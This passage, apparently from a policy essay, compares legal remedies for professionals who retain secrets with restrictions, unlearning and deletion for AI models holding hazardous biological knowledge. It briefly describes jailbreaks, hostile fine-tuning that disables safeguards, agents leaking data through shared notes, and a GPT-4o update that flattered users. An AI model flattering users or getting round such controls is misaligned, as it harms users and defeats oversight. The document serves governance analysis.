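A model presumed dangerous could also be restricted in some uses rather than withdrawn entirely. DeGrasse let Henderson and Dickey go on working in advertising. Other courts have used prosecution bars to keep lawyers out of certain patent work, and the judge in *Waymo v. Uber* barred one engineer from working on a single technology.

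A developer shouldn't be able to avoid the presumption by declining to run a recovery test. If a model was trained on hazardous material and nobody has tested what it kept, the evaluator should assume it kept the knowledge. PepsiCo showed that Redmond had been at the meeting where managers received the plan, and never had to test his memory.

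## Restricting the work of a person or model that may still know

A court that thinks someone may still know a secret can let them keep working but bar them from tasks where the secret would be useful. The order against PepsiCo's former manager barred him from an entire job for about six months. Judges in patent cases often issue narrower orders, because the people who know the secrets are usually the other side's lawyers.

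### Lawyers who have read an opponent's secrets

When one company sues another over a patent, its lawyers may read the defendant's confidential technical documents. Some of those lawyers also draft patent applications and negotiate their wording with the patent office, which is called patent prosecution. A lawyer who has read about the defendant's unreleased product could word her client's next application to cover it, perhaps without realising where the idea came from. A prosecution bar reduces this risk by keeping her from prosecuting patents in the same field for a time.

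The leading decision on these bars is the Federal Circuit's *In re Deutsche Bank* (2010). Island Intellectual Property had sued Deutsche Bank over three patents on services that automatically move customers' deposits between accounts. Island also had 19 related applications pending, at least 15 of them unpublished, so its lawyers could still change the wording of many applications. A magistrate judge imposed a bar on Island's trial lawyers but exempted the most important one, Charles Macedo, and Deutsche Bank challenged the exemption.

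Courts ordinarily just tell lawyers to use an opponent's documents only for the lawsuit. Circuit Judge Linn thought even lawyers who tried hard to obey might fail. He quoted the 1980 Exxon ruling that it is "very difficult for the human mind to compartmentalize and selectively suppress information".

Linn did not conclude that every lawyer who had seen secrets should give up patent work. Whoever asks for a bar has to show that it fits the risk in four respects. A temporary order in Island's case illustrates them:

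- **Triggering information.** The bar applied to anyone who read confidential material of a kind that could go into a patent application. Financial data would not normally trigger a bar.
- **Barred activities.** These lawyers could not advise on, supervise or help with patent prosecution.
- **Duration.** The bar lasted until a year after the lawsuit and any appeals had ended.
- **Subject matter.** It covered only patents on financial services that involve sweeping deposits between accounts.

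Courts decide exemptions lawyer by lawyer, and the side that wants one has the burden of proof. It must show that the lawyer's patent work is unlikely to involve "competitive decisionmaking", which means helping the client make choices in light of what a competitor is doing. A lawyer who only files paperwork or assigns staff would probably qualify, but one who decides what an application should claim probably would not. The side seeking the exemption must also show that losing its choice of lawyer would hurt it more than accidental use of the secrets would hurt its opponent. Linn admitted that this is hard to weigh, since the experience that makes a lawyer valuable to the client often creates the risk. He sent the question of Macedo's exemption back to the trial court, which had lacked a full record of what Macedo did.

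### Whether judges can disregard what they know

Linn supported his view of the human mind with a quotation rather than an experiment. Courts generally assume the opposite about judges, who often hear evidence they are legally required to ignore. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) tested that assumption by giving judges hypothetical cases and comparing the decisions of those who had learned inadmissible information with those of judges who had not.

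The judges had trouble disregarding a demand made in settlement talks, a private conversation between lawyer and client, an alleged rape victim's sexual history and a plaintiff's criminal record. They also had trouble disregarding information that the government had promised not to use at sentencing, a promise similar to the one in *Kastigar*. Such information influenced them even when the researchers had reminded them that it was inadmissible, or when they had ruled it inadmissible themselves.

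The judges did better in two situations. They managed to ignore what a search had found when deciding whether the police had good enough grounds for it, and they managed to ignore evidence that the police had obtained by violating a defendant's right to a lawyer. In the second situation, 20.7% of the judges who knew about the suppressed statement convicted the defendant, compared with 17.7% of those who did not, according to the blog post *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations* (2011).

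The difference was not statistically significant, but this is only weak evidence that the statement had no effect. An experiment would need about 2,700 judges in each group to reliably detect a real difference of three percentage points.

Jurors have similar difficulties. *Brain Lessons Limiting Instructions* (2025) quotes a review of 48 studies, which found that inadmissible evidence had a small but robust effect on verdicts even after a judge told jurors to disregard it. When the evidence favoured the prosecution, the instruction worked less well if the judge gave no reason for it, or said only that the evidence was illegally obtained.

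These findings support Linn's caution, though "very difficult" seems fairer than "impossible". They are only indirect evidence about patent lawyers, because a judge in an experiment decides a short case soon after reading it, while a lawyer may draft an application a year after seeing a secret. By then she might have forgotten the secret, or she might remember the idea but not where it came from.

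### Barriers between colleagues

A firm can also protect a secret by separating the people who know it from those who might misuse it. Lawyers call this an information barrier, an ethical wall or, in older cases, a Chinese wall. The leading English case is *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (House of Lords, 1998).

Between 1996 and 1998, the accounting firm KPMG helped Prince Jefri, the Sultan of Brunei's youngest brother, with a major lawsuit. About 168 of its staff worked for him, and the firm learned what he owned, where it was and which companies held it. In July 1998 the Brunei Investment Agency, which Jefri had once chaired, asked KPMG to find out where large sums from its funds had gone. The money could be traced to Jefri, but KPMG took the work without telling him.

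KPMG built a fairly elaborate barrier. It assigned about 50 people to the investigation after they confirmed that they had no confidential information about Jefri, although 11 of them had done some work for him. Most worked in Brunei, and the London staff used a restricted room in a separate building. The firm deleted the electronic files on Jefri's affairs from its servers. Its solicitors asked his former team whether they had discussed the work with outsiders, and 146 people said they had not. Another 23 had left the firm and could not be found.

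The House of Lords still ordered KPMG to stop. Under Lord Millett's test, a former client must first show that the firm holds confidential information that may be relevant to the new work. The firm must then show that there is no real risk of a leak, and a risk can be real without being substantial. According to the case summary *Conflicts of Duty with former Client*, KPMG's barrier failed because the firm had improvised it within one department, where large teams with changing members were used to working together. Millett thought a barrier should be "an established part of the organisational structure of the firm", as Accountancy Age's *Big Five* (1999) reported. Lord Hope justified strictness on the practical ground that, after a leak, it may be very difficult to prove how and when the information got out.

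The order was narrow in that KPMG could go on auditing the agency. Later judges have accepted barriers that firms set up for a particular case. CMS's *High Court refuses to restrain city firm from acting against former client* describes a ruling in favour of the law firm Simmons & Simmons, which had put up an effective barrier as soon as practicable.

The firm bears this heavy burden because a client places trust in a professional adviser. Legal Futures' *Court of Appeal upholds law firm's Chinese wall* reports a 2020 case in which the complaining company had never been the firm's client, so it had to prove that the barrier did not work. The Court of Appeal has also said that the KPMG ruling does not justify giving employers the same protection against ordinary employees, according to Employment Cases Update's *Caterpillar Logistics Services (UK) Ltd v de Crean*.

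### A memory that something might trigger

English judges have also considered how to treat someone who remembers nothing now but might remember later. The Independent's *Solicitors can later act for opposing party* (1995) reports a case about a solicitor who had been a partner in a firm's intellectual property department. The firm represented three companies in a dispute over patents relating to the hepatitis C virus, but he did not work on the dispute. Two and a half years after he moved to another firm, a defendant in the dispute hired his new firm.

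The solicitor said he had no confidential information about the three companies, and nobody questioned his honesty. The companies feared that something in the case might trigger his memory. Mr Justice Lightman agreed that the law should protect information a person could recall if prompted, as well as information he already remembered. He put the burden on the solicitor to show that there was no risk, but refused to stop him because, on the facts, there was no real risk that he had relevant information.

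The companies' fear was reasonable. In the Bjorks' experiment, seeing four of the words that students had been told to forget brought back the interference from the rest. A case file could contain many more reminders. However, this solicitor won mainly because he had probably never learned the secrets, so the case doesn't establish that a court would accept forgetting by someone who had certainly learned them.

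In the High Court's *Western Avenue Properties Ltd & Anor v Soni & Anor* (2017), Sadhana Soni had certainly been exposed to her old clients' information. She had spent about 11 months as the in-house lawyer for a property company and a businessman, and later agreed to act for a family in a dispute with both. She asked her regulator for advice first, and it warned her that she might use the information subconsciously. Judge Curran accepted that she had acted conscientiously and probably did not intend to break her duties, but he barred her from the dispute because neither fact reduced the risk of subconscious use. He also held that the effect on her new clients was irrelevant, whereas Linn would have weighed it.

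Another solicitor, who admitted knowing one side's secrets in an arbitration, joined the firm that represented an opponent. The solicitor promised not to discuss the case with the colleagues handling it, and the appeal court found no real risk that an experienced solicitor of integrity would accidentally disclose anything, according to i-law. This decision can be reconciled with Soni's case because the second solicitor could stay away from the people doing the work. Soni was going to do the work herself, so no barrier could keep anything she remembered out of it.

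The same is true of a model whose weights contain hazardous knowledge. A developer can run two copies and stop them from communicating, but both copies start with the same knowledge.

### Keeping one engineer off lidar

Judge William Alsup had to design a restriction for the engineer Anthony Levandowski in *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al* (2017), a dispute over lidar, the laser sensors that help self-driving cars detect their surroundings. Alsup found compelling evidence that Levandowski had downloaded more than 14,000 confidential files just before leaving Waymo. Uber then bought Levandowski's new company for about $680 million and put him in charge of its self-driving cars.

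Uber said its searches had found none of the files on its servers. This did not reassure Alsup, because Levandowski could consult them on his own devices, and such misuse might be "virtually untraceable". If Uber's lidar suddenly improved, the company could attribute the improvement to his talent. Uber also could not find any document showing that it had put up a barrier around him.

Waymo asked Alsup to stop Uber from using 121 alleged Waymo trade secrets. He refused because some of them were not secrets, Waymo had traced few of them into Uber's technology, and a ban on all of them could have halted Uber's work until the trial. In May 2017 he instead ordered Uber to take Levandowski off lidar and to do everything it could to stop him from discussing the subject with its staff, suppliers or customers. The order put little burden on Uber, which had recently taken him off lidar itself.

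Most of the order was about tracing where the information had gone and monitoring Uber. Uber had to return the files and give a sworn account of everyone who had seen or heard any of their contents. It also had to list every communication in which Levandowski had mentioned lidar to its staff or suppliers, including phone calls and private conversations. A special master, an outsider working for the court, would visit Uber's offices and monitor communications.

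The order fits the risk well by Linn's standards. The download triggered it, and it barred Levandowski from working on lidar while leaving him free to work on the rest of the car. But the evidence against him was unusually strong, so the case is weak support for restricting an engineer who merely remembers her old job.

### When past reading limits future reading

A bank analyst who has seen one oil company's private plans should not advise its competitor. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned this restriction into a rule that a computer can enforce by controlling access to files.

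Each file *o* belongs to a company, *y(o)*, and each company belongs to a group of competitors, *x(o)*. The computer records every file that a person opens. It then lets her open a new file *o* only if, for every file *o′* she has already opened,

$$y(o') = y(o) \quad \text{or} \quad x(o') \neq x(o)$$

In other words, the new file must come from the same company as the old one or from a company that does not compete with it. An analyst can start with the files of either Oil Company A or Oil Company B, but the computer will then block her from the other's. She can still open Bank A's files. The temporary order gave Macedo a similar choice between reading Deutsche Bank's secrets and continuing to prosecute patents in the field.

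Under this rule alone, information can still leak through a third company's file. Suppose one analyst has access to Oil Company A and Bank A, and another has access to Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first copies Oil Company A's plans into Bank A's file, the second can read them there. Brewer and Nash therefore added a rule that nobody may write to one company's files while able to read another company's confidential ones. They made an exception for information disguised so well that readers cannot tell which company it came from.

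The rules treat everything the analyst has opened as permanently known, whether or not she remembers it. This is safe but can be expensive, because a bank that advises five competing oil companies needs at least five analysts, and it may need more if several of them choose the same company first. The computer tracks only the files it has supplied, so it would miss anything an analyst learned in an earlier job.

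A developer could apply the rules to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using files and software tools. An agent that had opened restricted virology papers could lose access to laboratory equipment for the rest of its session. The rule about writing would also matter because an agent could save notes that another agent, with access to the equipment, later read. A new session would start with an empty record, which would be misleading if the model had learned the papers' contents in training. The developer would then have to start every session as if the agent had already read them.

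### Fitting a restriction to a model

Linn's four requirements are a useful guide for a hosted model, which runs on its developer's servers and which outsiders can use only through the developer. If an evaluator finds that such a model still has hazardous knowledge about viruses after unlearning, the developer could adopt terms like these.

| Question | Possible term |
|---|---|
| What triggers the restriction? | A recovery test brings back hazardous knowledge that a never-exposed baseline lacks, or the developer has not run one |
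| Which uses does it close? | Detailed help with laboratory work on listed viruses, control of biology equipment, and fine-tuning on related subjects |
| Whom does it cover? | Everyone except users whom the developer has approved individually |
| When does it end? | When a new version passes a recovery test that the evaluator chose in advance |

Ordinary biology should not trigger the restriction, much as financial data would not normally trigger a prosecution bar. The prohibited uses should also be narrow enough that a medical student can still ask how a vaccine works. But the restriction has to cover fine-tuned versions of the model, and models distilled from it until someone has tested them, since they may have the same knowledge.

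Anyone seeking approved access should bear the burden of justifying it, as lawyers do, and a job title is not enough. Linn refused to treat all patent lawyers alike, and a virologist who wants help summarising articles may not need the closed uses. She would have to explain what she is working on and why the restricted version is inadequate. The difficulty Linn noticed also arises here, because the people who could do the most good with the knowledge are often those most able to misuse it.

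A model differs most from a lawyer in when the restriction should end. A year after a lawsuit, the secrets may be out of date, and the lawyer may have forgotten many of them. A model's weights do not change unless someone changes them, so waiting helps only if the knowledge itself becomes harmless. It makes more sense to end the restriction when the model passes a test. The developer should still review the restriction at fixed dates, in case it causes more problems than expected or no version of the model ever passes.

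Somebody also has to enforce the restriction. Instructing the model to keep its knowledge out of its answers would be like relying on Levandowski's promise, which Alsup called "cold comfort". The developer needs filters, identity checks and monitoring outside the model, preferably before anyone finds a problem. Outside auditors could do the special master's job, and they would have better records than Uber could offer, because a hosted service can log every request automatically.

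Millett's standard of no real risk, taken literally, would rule out hosting almost any model with hazardous knowledge, because jailbreaks are a real risk. Linn's balancing seems more workable, as long as the evaluator gives great weight to the size of the possible harm. It would let a developer keep a model available for vaccine research if the safeguards were strong and the remaining risk was small.

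### Hosted and open-weight models

These restrictions work only while the developer controls access. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a research review, explains that once the weights are public, users can skip the filters, and the developer cannot check who they are, watch for misuse or close anyone's account. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards.

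A developer also can't recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosts, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when the review was written. OpenAI could stop offering that model, but existing copies would still work.

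Before release, an open-weight model therefore needs strong evidence that any severe hazardous capability has been removed, while a hosted model may be acceptable without such evidence. That evidence is hard to produce. Researchers who design safeguards for finished models often report that the safeguards withstand hostile fine-tuning on thousands of examples. But when other teams tried to break such safeguards, the best one the reviewers knew of lasted only several hundred training steps. The reviewers also knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release.

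Even when unlearning succeeds, a user can connect an open-weight model to a search engine and let it look up the removed information. The reviewers suspected that a model, like a person, would search less effectively on a subject it doesn't know, but they knew of no direct test of this in large models.

A developer can postpone the irreversible step by releasing a model in stages. It might first give a small group access through its servers, then a larger one, and publish the weights only after studying how people use the model. The review also describes three more technical kinds of partial release:

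- **Split deployment** puts some of the model's layers on the user's computer and keeps the rest on the developer's server. Attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part, and nobody knows well how much a developer would have to hide. The constant communication also slows the model down.
- **Hardware locking** makes the model run only on approved, secure chips, which many users and smaller developers may not have.
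- **Homomorphic encryption** allows calculations on data that stay encrypted, so the developer could publish an encrypted model and keep control over what goes into it. Existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, far fewer than a modern language model has.

For a large model, access through the developer's servers is the most practical of these options. However, a hosted service may not allow independent researchers to study a model in all the ways that open weights do. The reviewers cite DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose release allowed independent safety research on a system close to the most advanced of its time. A developer could partly address this limitation by giving vetted researchers deeper access.

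Hosting gives no protection once someone steals the weights. The developer could also publish the weights, for example when newer models have made the old one less valuable. In that case, the evaluator should require the same evidence of removal as for any other open-weight release, even if the hosted model has never caused harm.

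## What courts and regulators order when a model holds what it should not

Courts and regulators can order a company to change a model, destroy it or restrict its use. They usually have to decide first whether the model contains the disputed material. This is harder than searching a laptop for copied files, because a model's weights have no separate entry for each document or fact. In recent copyright cases, courts in Munich, London and Delhi have given different answers.

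### Song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, a German society that licenses music for songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. Both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. With web search off, GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were. The answers included recognisable parts of all nine songs, some word for word, along with invented lines.

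In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court (LG München I) ruled mostly in GEMA's favour. According to the court's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a model is a copy of a work if the work is "reproducibly contained" in it. It doesn't matter that the lyrics are spread over many weights or that nobody can point to them. The court compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards part of the original sound but still copies the song.

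OpenAI argued that GEMA's lawyers had provoked the answers. To show how easily a user can do this, it gave ChatGPT 13 small riddles whose combined answers made up lines from two of the songs. The court thought this example helped GEMA, because OpenAI had needed to steer the model much more than a plain question does. The court also ruled out chance, even for a passage of only 15 words that it relied on. If a model that had never seen the song had a one-in-four chance of guessing each word, it would get all 15 right only about once in a billion attempts.

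The court added that simple prompts were only a way to prove that the models had memorised the lyrics. A model could contain a work even if extracting it required special knowledge, such as full access to the weights. On this view, lyrics that unlearning had only hidden would probably still be in the model. Łucki and colleagues had that kind of access when they recovered knowledge of dangerous biology. The court's remark did not affect the result, because GEMA had obtained the lyrics with ordinary questions.

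OpenAI's appeal was still pending when Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) reported on a later GEMA case.

### Pictures in London

A week before GEMA won, the English High Court rejected a related argument from Getty Images, which licenses photographs. Getty had sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It argued instead that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" of Getty's pictures into the country by offering the model there.

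Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, but held that something that had never contained a copy could not be an infringing copy. Getty's pictures had changed the weights during training, but the finished weights did not store them. However, she found that some early versions of the model had infringed Getty's trade marks by generating images with its watermarks. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright point.

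The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The Munich court had long passages of lyrics as evidence, while the London judge found that the model stored no pictures. If Getty had shown that users could get the model to produce a near-copy of one of its photographs, the judge might have had to decide whether that counted as storage.

### News articles in Delhi

Unlike GEMA, the Indian news agency ANI relied on ChatGPT answers that could have come from the web. It offered nine of them as evidence that OpenAI's models had memorised its articles, and asked the Delhi High Court for an order against OpenAI until the case came to trial. But the articles that the court listed dated from August and September 2024, after OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 (in April 2022) and GPT-4o (in April 2024). In *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. v. Open AI Opco LLC* (2026), Justice Amit Bansal therefore concluded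 provisionally that ChatGPT had retrieved the articles from the web while answering, and he refused the order on 24 July.

Bansal relied partly on a US case in which authors sued Meta. Their expert tested the Meta model most prone to repeating its training data, and in 60% of tests she got it to produce 50 words and punctuation marks from their books. Bansal called such amounts insignificant, whereas the Munich court had thought 25 words of a chorus were enough. The difference makes some sense because a chorus is a large part of a song and 50 words are a tiny part of a book. Still, it shows that a count of matching words means little by itself, and with hazardous knowledge, a single sentence could be the part that helps someone most.

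Bansal distinguished the Munich case partly because GEMA had used ordinary prompts. According to Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment*, ANI had used prompts designed to extract its text and still obtained no substantial copying. Bansal held that storing ANI's articles during training was copying, even if the storage was temporary, but that an exception for private use and research covered it. He left memorisation for the trial. ANI has appealed, and Bar and Bench's *ANI files appeal before Delhi HC challenging denial of interim relief* gave 8 September 2026 as the hearing date.

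Safety evaluators could find material like ANI's useful, because a model cannot have memorised a paper that came out after its training ended. If the model answers questions about such a paper as well as questions about papers a developer claims to have removed, web search or general knowledge may explain both results. An evaluator who wants to know what is in the weights should turn web search off, as GEMA's lawyers did.

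### When recovery is unlikely enough

European privacy law applies to personal data but not to anonymous information, so regulators need to know whether a model trained on personal data is itself anonymous. Under Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, a body made up mainly of the EU's national privacy regulators, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from it is insignificant. The likelihood that a user could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not, must also be insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

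The Board's test is more practical for unlearning than the Munich court's remark about full access to the weights. It excludes methods that nobody is reasonably likely to use, whereas almost any safeguard might fail against an attacker with unlimited skill and time. It also takes into account how a company releases a model. A model that only the company's own staff can use will face fewer attackers and fewer methods of attack than one whose weights anyone can download.

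A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to keep documents that support the claim, including the results of tests against known attacks. If the documents do not show that the model is anonymous, the regulator can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof, as the prosecution does under *Kastigar*.

The Board gave no number for "insignificant". An evaluator who borrowed this test for dangerous biological knowledge should set the limit much lower than for someone's home address. The evaluator would also have to decide whether the limit applied to each query or to the model's whole period of use, since small chances add up over many queries.

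### Orders that forbid a result

The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics both in its models and in ChatGPT's answers. Each breach could cost up to €250,000. OpenAI could choose how to comply, and Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests combining filters, licences and retraining. Filters could keep the lyrics out of answers but would leave them in the weights, so they would satisfy only the part of the order that covers answers. A licence from GEMA would satisfy both parts. Licensing is not an option for a hazardous capability, because nobody can sell permission to endanger the public.

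OpenAI asked for a six-month grace period, which it said was about how long it would take to train a new model. The court refused because GEMA had sent a warning letter more than a year earlier, giving OpenAI enough time to train one. A safety regulator could reasonably likewise count a developer's time from the first credible report of a problem. For a serious hazard, though, it would also need to restrict access to the model during that time.

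The same court went further in July 2026, in a case against Suno, a music generator company. Its judgment, LG München I (2026), protected five musical works and the chorus of a sixth. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250 000 euro penalty* reports that Suno must stop storing the works "as parameters or other data structures" and stop offering the model in Germany. That ruling was not final either when Reed Smith wrote about it.

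OpenAI could try to comply by unlearning the lyrics. GEMA would presumably ask its simple questions again, and if the model produced a recognisable verse, the unlearning would have failed. If no lyrics appeared, the court would have to decide whether to order a stronger test. Its remark about full access to the weights suggests that it might order one, and a recovery test would be an obvious choice.

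### Deleting the model

Regulators in the United States have used a blunter remedy. In January 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their pictures and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had used faces from users' photos to train face recognition software that it offered to other businesses.

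Under a settlement with the FTC, Everalbum had to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts, the face data it had collected without consent, and the models it had developed with users' photos. If it had deleted only the photos, the company would have kept most of what it had gained from them. FTC Commissioner Rohit Chopra said the order made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception".

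*The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces this kind of order to the FTC's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. That order covered any work product, including algorithms, that "originated, in whole or in part, from" the unlawful data. Later orders use similar words. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule because a single unlawful record is enough to require a model's deletion, whatever the record contributed.

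Suppose a hospital trains a model on ten million scans and later learns it had no permission to use 40 of them. Removing those 40 might not measurably change the model, but the FTC's wording would still require the hospital to destroy it, even if doctors relied on it every day.

The FTC usually justifies ordering a company to delete a model on the grounds that wrongdoers should give up what they gained, which lawyers call disgorgement. But Wilf-Townsend points out that disgorgement covers only gains that the wrongdoing caused. He accepts that the FTC's orders so far may have been reasonable. His main concern is private lawsuits, where the threat of losing a company's most valuable model could turn a small claim into an enormous one. When he wrote, no court had ruled on model deletion as a remedy.

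Wilf-Townsend would have courts consider what the defendant knew, how much it was to blame, how much deleting the model would burden everyone involved compared with keeping it, and whether a narrower remedy would work. For privacy and copyright, this approach is better than a rule that ignores how much the data contributed to the model. A company that secretly collected most of its training data would be a good candidate for deletion, but the hospital would not.

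These factors need adjusting for hazardous capabilities. Blame should count for much less, since a model trained on dangerous papers by accident may be as dangerous as one trained on them knowingly. The unlawful data's share of the training set is also a poor guide, for the reason Atari's dispute with Nintendo illustrated. Comparing the harm a remedy would prevent with the harm it would cause would often decide the matter. If a model could help cause an epidemic and no narrower remedy worked, destroying it could be proportionate even if the developer had broken no law. A regulator would still need legal power to order this.

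Deletion also avoids the need to prove what the weights contain. The order has to cover backups, fine-tuned versions and models distilled from the original, and the words "in whole or in part" would probably do so. It cannot reach copies of an open-weight model that other people have already downloaded.

### Unlearning as a lesser remedy

A narrower remedy depends largely on whether unlearning works. *Forget Me Not?*, a 2026 article by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad in the *Columbia Science and Technology Law Review*, argues that regulators should match the remedy to the harm, ordering the destruction of whole models only in serious cases and targeted unlearning in lesser ones. Under this approach, the hospital would remove the influence of the 40 scans and keep its model.

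One proposal is to use unlearning as a partial remedy alongside other protections, such as collecting less data. Companies would use more rigorous methods, including exact unlearning, for legally significant deletion requests, because these methods leave a record that an auditor can check. They would use filters for everyday safety. This division makes sense for a hosted service, but developers can rarely afford the rigorous methods for large models.

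Hutson and colleagues also warn that a model may behave just like one trained without the deleted data and still keep traces of that data. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model, which kept hidden traces of Korean, is a very similar case. It would have satisfied an order that required only matching behaviour.

Justin Pierce and Brandon Phemester of the law firm Venable are more pessimistic in Bloomberg Government's *Trade Secrets Risk Exiting a One-Way Door* (2026). They say that a company usually cannot get its confidential information removed once an AI system has absorbed it. Unlearning is still experimental, and researchers have sometimes recovered part of what a model was supposed to have lost. Filters suppress the information without removing it. The closest thing to a real remedy is retraining on clean data, which they say can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. They cite estimates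 of $78 million for training GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

Pierce and Phemester advise companies on protecting their secrets, and assuming that removal will fail is wise for that purpose. They go too far in finding a consistent legal principle that secrecy is lost as soon as a system absorbs the information. They cite two examples. In *Waymo v. Uber*, the judge refused Waymo's request for a ban covering all 121 alleged secrets. In the other, Everalbum settled a case over consumers' photos that involved no trade secrets.

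Their evidence is a good reason not to order unlearning without checking that it worked, but the high cost of retraining is a reason to let a developer try something cheaper first. A court could account for both by specifying the result the developer must achieve and a test for it, as the Munich court partly did. The developer would have, say, three months to produce a version that passed a recovery test chosen by an independent evaluator, and would have to restrict the old version in the meantime. If the new version failed, the developer would have to retrain the model or withdraw it.

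The FTC and Munich orders either require a company to delete a model or forbid a result, so unlearning is at most one way to comply. The European Data Protection Board comes closer to accepting unlearning. Its opinion says that techniques that try to remove or suppress personal data after training can count in a developer's favour when a regulator weighs the developer's interests against people's rights. The Board does not treat using them as proof that the data are gone. It also says that regulators may order a developer to erase unlawfully used data, or even the model itself, if the order is proportionate.

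### What AI safety law requires

Copyright and privacy law mostly cover particular material, whereas AI safety law covers what a model might do. The main example is the EU's AI Act, which sets its strictest rules for high-risk systems and the most capable general-purpose models. High-risk systems include some that could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Their providers must eliminate or reduce the risks they identify "as far as technically feasible" through design and development. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate "systemic risk", meaning harm that could spread widely, for example to public health or security.

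Marino and colleagues looked through the Act for duties that unlearning could help a provider meet. They found six uses:

- making a system more accurate, for instance by removing the influence of wrongly labelled medical records
- reducing bias
- protecting confidential training data from attackers
- undoing data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data
- reducing other risks from what a model generates
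- complying with copyright law

Removing a hazardous capability falls under the fifth use. Marino and colleagues count only changes to the model itself as unlearning, so a filter would not qualify, though a provider might still use one to meet the same duty.

The standard of proof depends on what unlearning is used for. A provider that removes bad records to make a diagnostic system more accurate can measure accuracy before and after, without checking whether traces of the records survive. It may not have to find every bad record, although Marino and colleagues cite research suggesting that removing only some of them can backfire. If the provider is removing a hazardous capability, surviving traces could defeat the purpose, because an attacker might use them to restore the capability.

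Marino and colleagues argue that unlearning will not help providers much in complying with the Act until researchers improve the methods and lawmakers clear up several ambiguities. One is whether a provider that corrects unlawful training data must also remove its influence from models it has already trained. If so, unlearning would be a cheaper way to comply than retraining, as long as regulators accepted the evidence that it had worked.

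The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives more detail, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Marino and colleagues had only a first draft, which listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as systemic risks, and the version published in July 2025 kept them. Its examples of safety measures include filtering the training data, training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and releasing a model in stages. The code does not require developers to show that they have removed a capability.

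A developer can therefore leave hazardous knowledge in a hosted model if other safeguards reduce the risk enough. But the code also requires safety measures to withstand attacks such as jailbreaking and hostile fine-tuning, given how the developer will release the model. The developer of an open-weight model probably could not meet that requirement for a severe hazard without running something like a recovery test.
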